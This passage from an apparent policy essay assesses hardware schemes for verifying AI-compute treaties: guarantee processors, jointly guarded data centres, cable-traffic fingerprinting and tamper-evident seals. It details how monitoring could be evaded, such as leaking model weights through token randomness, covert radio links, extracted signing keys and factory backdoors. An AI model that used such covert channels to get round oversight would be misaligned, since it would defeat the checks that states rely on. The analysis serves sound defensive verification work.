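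Rival states would also have to examine who can stop the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its AI chip unless the processor receives a firmware update about every three months. This would keep the security up to date, but anyone able to withhold updates could disable the chips. The states could require several governments to approve changes to the rules, and could agree that the old firmware keeps working if they fail to approve a new version. They could also use the design files to prove that no outside message can set off the tamper response, which Petrie and colleagues keep separate from the guarantee processor.

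None of this would settle the H20 dispute. A guarantee processor might block a remote shutdown command, but it could not stop a timer inside the AI chip from going off after 500 hours.

### Inspecting the hardware and code together

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a finished advanced chip is difficult to check, because complete imaging destroys the chip and there is no known way to prove that the surviving chips are identical to it. Rival states could build advanced chips together, but companies such as TSMC and Nvidia would resist because their trade secrets would be at risk. Building a simple checking device together is easier, because the device can use an older manufacturing process that both sides can inspect.

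In one scheme, inspectors from both sides first go through the claimant's data centre to confirm what hardware it contains and how it is connected. Cameras and other sensors then monitor it for changes. As it runs, the data centre produces cryptographic commitments to its data, code and models, which the verifier stores. The claimant later takes the original files to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments and run the verifier's tests on them. Only the results leave the building, so the verifier doesn't see the models and the claimant doesn't see the tests.

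Harack and colleagues suggest two ways to produce the commitments. The first uses the confidential-computing features of existing chips and could start soon. They published this in July 2025, and three months later TEE.fail showed that a person with physical access to a server could extract its signing keys. The scheme may still work, because it already assumes constant monitoring, but it now relies much more on the cameras and seals than on the cryptography. The second uses new network devices. The claimant, the verifier and a third country could each supply one, and an alarm would go off if the three devices produced different commitments.

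The inspections should be easier to accept than those of the Cold War, because a person walking through a data centre cannot see the contents of a model. But there are millions of AI chips, too many to examine frequently, and they often break. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors check everything once, return for random visits, and be present when the claimant replaces hardware.

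The hardest remaining task would be to verify that the data centre has no hidden link to the outside. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that this is getting harder as transmitters and drones shrink. A claimant could also hide information in legitimate results, using digits that look like random noise. The neutral data centre also needs fast chips, which one of the two sides may have designed, so it has a similar problem to the original one. Keeping the neutral data centre offline would reduce the risk of leaks. Running the same tests on chips from both sides would help to expose false results.

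### Recording traffic without a shared processor

In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues proposed a method that does not need a chip both sides trust, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their device sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, computes hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier can later select some of the hashes and request the matching data, which the claimant must hand over to a secure facility for checking.

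The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. The claimant fears that this processor will send secrets along with them, so a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the claimant a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The claimant computes the same hashes and checks that the beam contains nothing else. The claimant's own device also evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the verifier's processor encodes secrets in tiny delays. The verifier uses its own splitter to check that this device hasn't changed the hashes.

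The claimant could hide messages too, for example in the labels that computers attach to each packet of data. Some of these labels have to be unpredictable for security reasons, so the device overwrites them with random numbers. If either side chose the numbers alone, it could use them to send messages. Instead, the claimant picks a number *a* and the verifier picks a number *b*. Each commits to its number before seeing the other's, and the device uses

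*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*

As long as one of them chose at random, *r* is random, and neither could have steered it.

The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's own answers. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and small rounding differences make it hard to repeat a calculation exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a claimant could hide about 0.1 bits in each token without failing a later check. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could then leak

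200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a stolen or forbidden one-terabyte model would leak out in a little over two days. This is the worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the claimant controls all of its output. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

The verifier could close most of the larger gap by exactly repeating a sample of the work, either on identical chips or on a software model of them. Khattak and Mikaitis's bit-exact models of tensor cores are a first step towards such a software model, but nobody has yet extended them to a complete AI system. The sample need not be large, since checking 3,200 random records would very probably expose a claimant who had misreported one in a thousand.

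This design avoids the problem of matching a shared processor to its layout, but somebody has to verify that the monitored cables are the only way for data to leave the building, including by radio, power line or heat. The device makes it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the data centre but doesn't prevent the work itself, so a treaty that banned the work would need more sensors inside. The evidence for the design is also still limited. Cankaya and colleagues had tested only a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built similar filters that run at full speed, but no one had tested the whole design in hardware.

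### Is it enough for tampering to leave traces?

All these proposals depend on seals, enclosures or cameras, and a determined state can probably defeat any of them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari argues that such checks could still work. Ansari distinguishes companies that want to avoid rules, well-funded groups that can attack selected chips, and states with laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits. Even for a state, editing thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive. The hardware should therefore be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can find traces of an attack afterwards, but it doesn't have to be tamper-proof. International nuclear inspections work on a similar principle.

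This is convincing for a limit on training large models, because such training takes thousands of chips and often months, which gives the verifier many chances to find a broken seal. It is less convincing when a single chip is enough. Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker might need to break into only one device to take a powerful model out of the system, and finding the broken seal later would not bring the model back. Signing keys are another exception, because one extracted key can sign any number of false reports. The verifier would therefore also need to know how much work each registered chip could plausibly have done.

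Tamper evidence works only against cheats who want to avoid detection. Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for checking what a chip has done, but not for promises about what it will do. A government that decides to leave a treaty can break every seal in public and keep using the chips. To prevent that, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could bypass its protection. Such an enclosure is much harder to build and much harder for the owner to accept.

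The argument also has a gap, because seals offer only partial protection against a compromised supply chain, which Ansari considers the most serious threat from a state. A seal can reveal only tampering that happens after it is applied, so a backdoor that a factory built into every chip would leave all the seals intact. States that settled for tamper-evident hardware would still need to oversee its design and manufacture.

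### How long would replacement take?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip companies would need one to four years to build new security hardware into their leading designs. Older chips would then remain relevant to training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites figures of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment, which add up to a similar five and a half to eight years.

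Both totals rest on rough guesses about how fast companies can redesign a chip. Petrie and Aarne's total also assumes that the world's computing power keeps growing quickly, so that old chips become a small share of it. If growth slows, the old chips will matter for longer. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, followed by inspections and, where possible, added guarantee processors. They admit that it would be very hard to prove that no government had a secret data centre.

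External devices could arrive much sooner. Harack and colleagues think designing, building and installing them might take as little as several months with a focused effort. This seems optimistic, given that nuclear inspectors spent three decades on a simpler device without getting one that both sides accepted. Building the electronics may well take only months, but persuading two rivals to trust them could take far longer.

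### Whose design tools?

Designing any of these devices and checking the design would require EDA software. In 2025 the United States restricted sales of this software to China by the three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, a German company whose EDA business is based in the United States. It lifted the restriction after about six weeks as part of a trade truce, but Chinese officials had seen that a rival could interrupt their access to the tools during a dispute, when they would most want to check a chip.

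Even with access, neither government would accept a verdict from software that the other controls. For formal verification, they could exchange recorded proofs, which each side could check with a small program of its own. For simulation, both sides could run the same tests on their own simulators and compare the results.

Checking the layout is harder. A verifier could in principle rerun the claimant's tools on the RTL and check whether they produce the same layout. But Baker and colleagues note that the tools may not give the same result twice, and that a modern chip design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once. Equivalence checking avoids reproducing the layout, but each state would want its own checker. That is much less realistic for an AI chip, but it is a realistic goal for a guarantee processor or a traffic recorder, because open-source tools can already turn small designs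 into layouts for older manufacturing processes.

A treaty could promise both sides access to commercial tools, but the government that made the promise could break it. It would be safer to install working copies on computers at the neutral data centre before the treaty takes effect, with licences that don't expire and don't need to contact the supplier.
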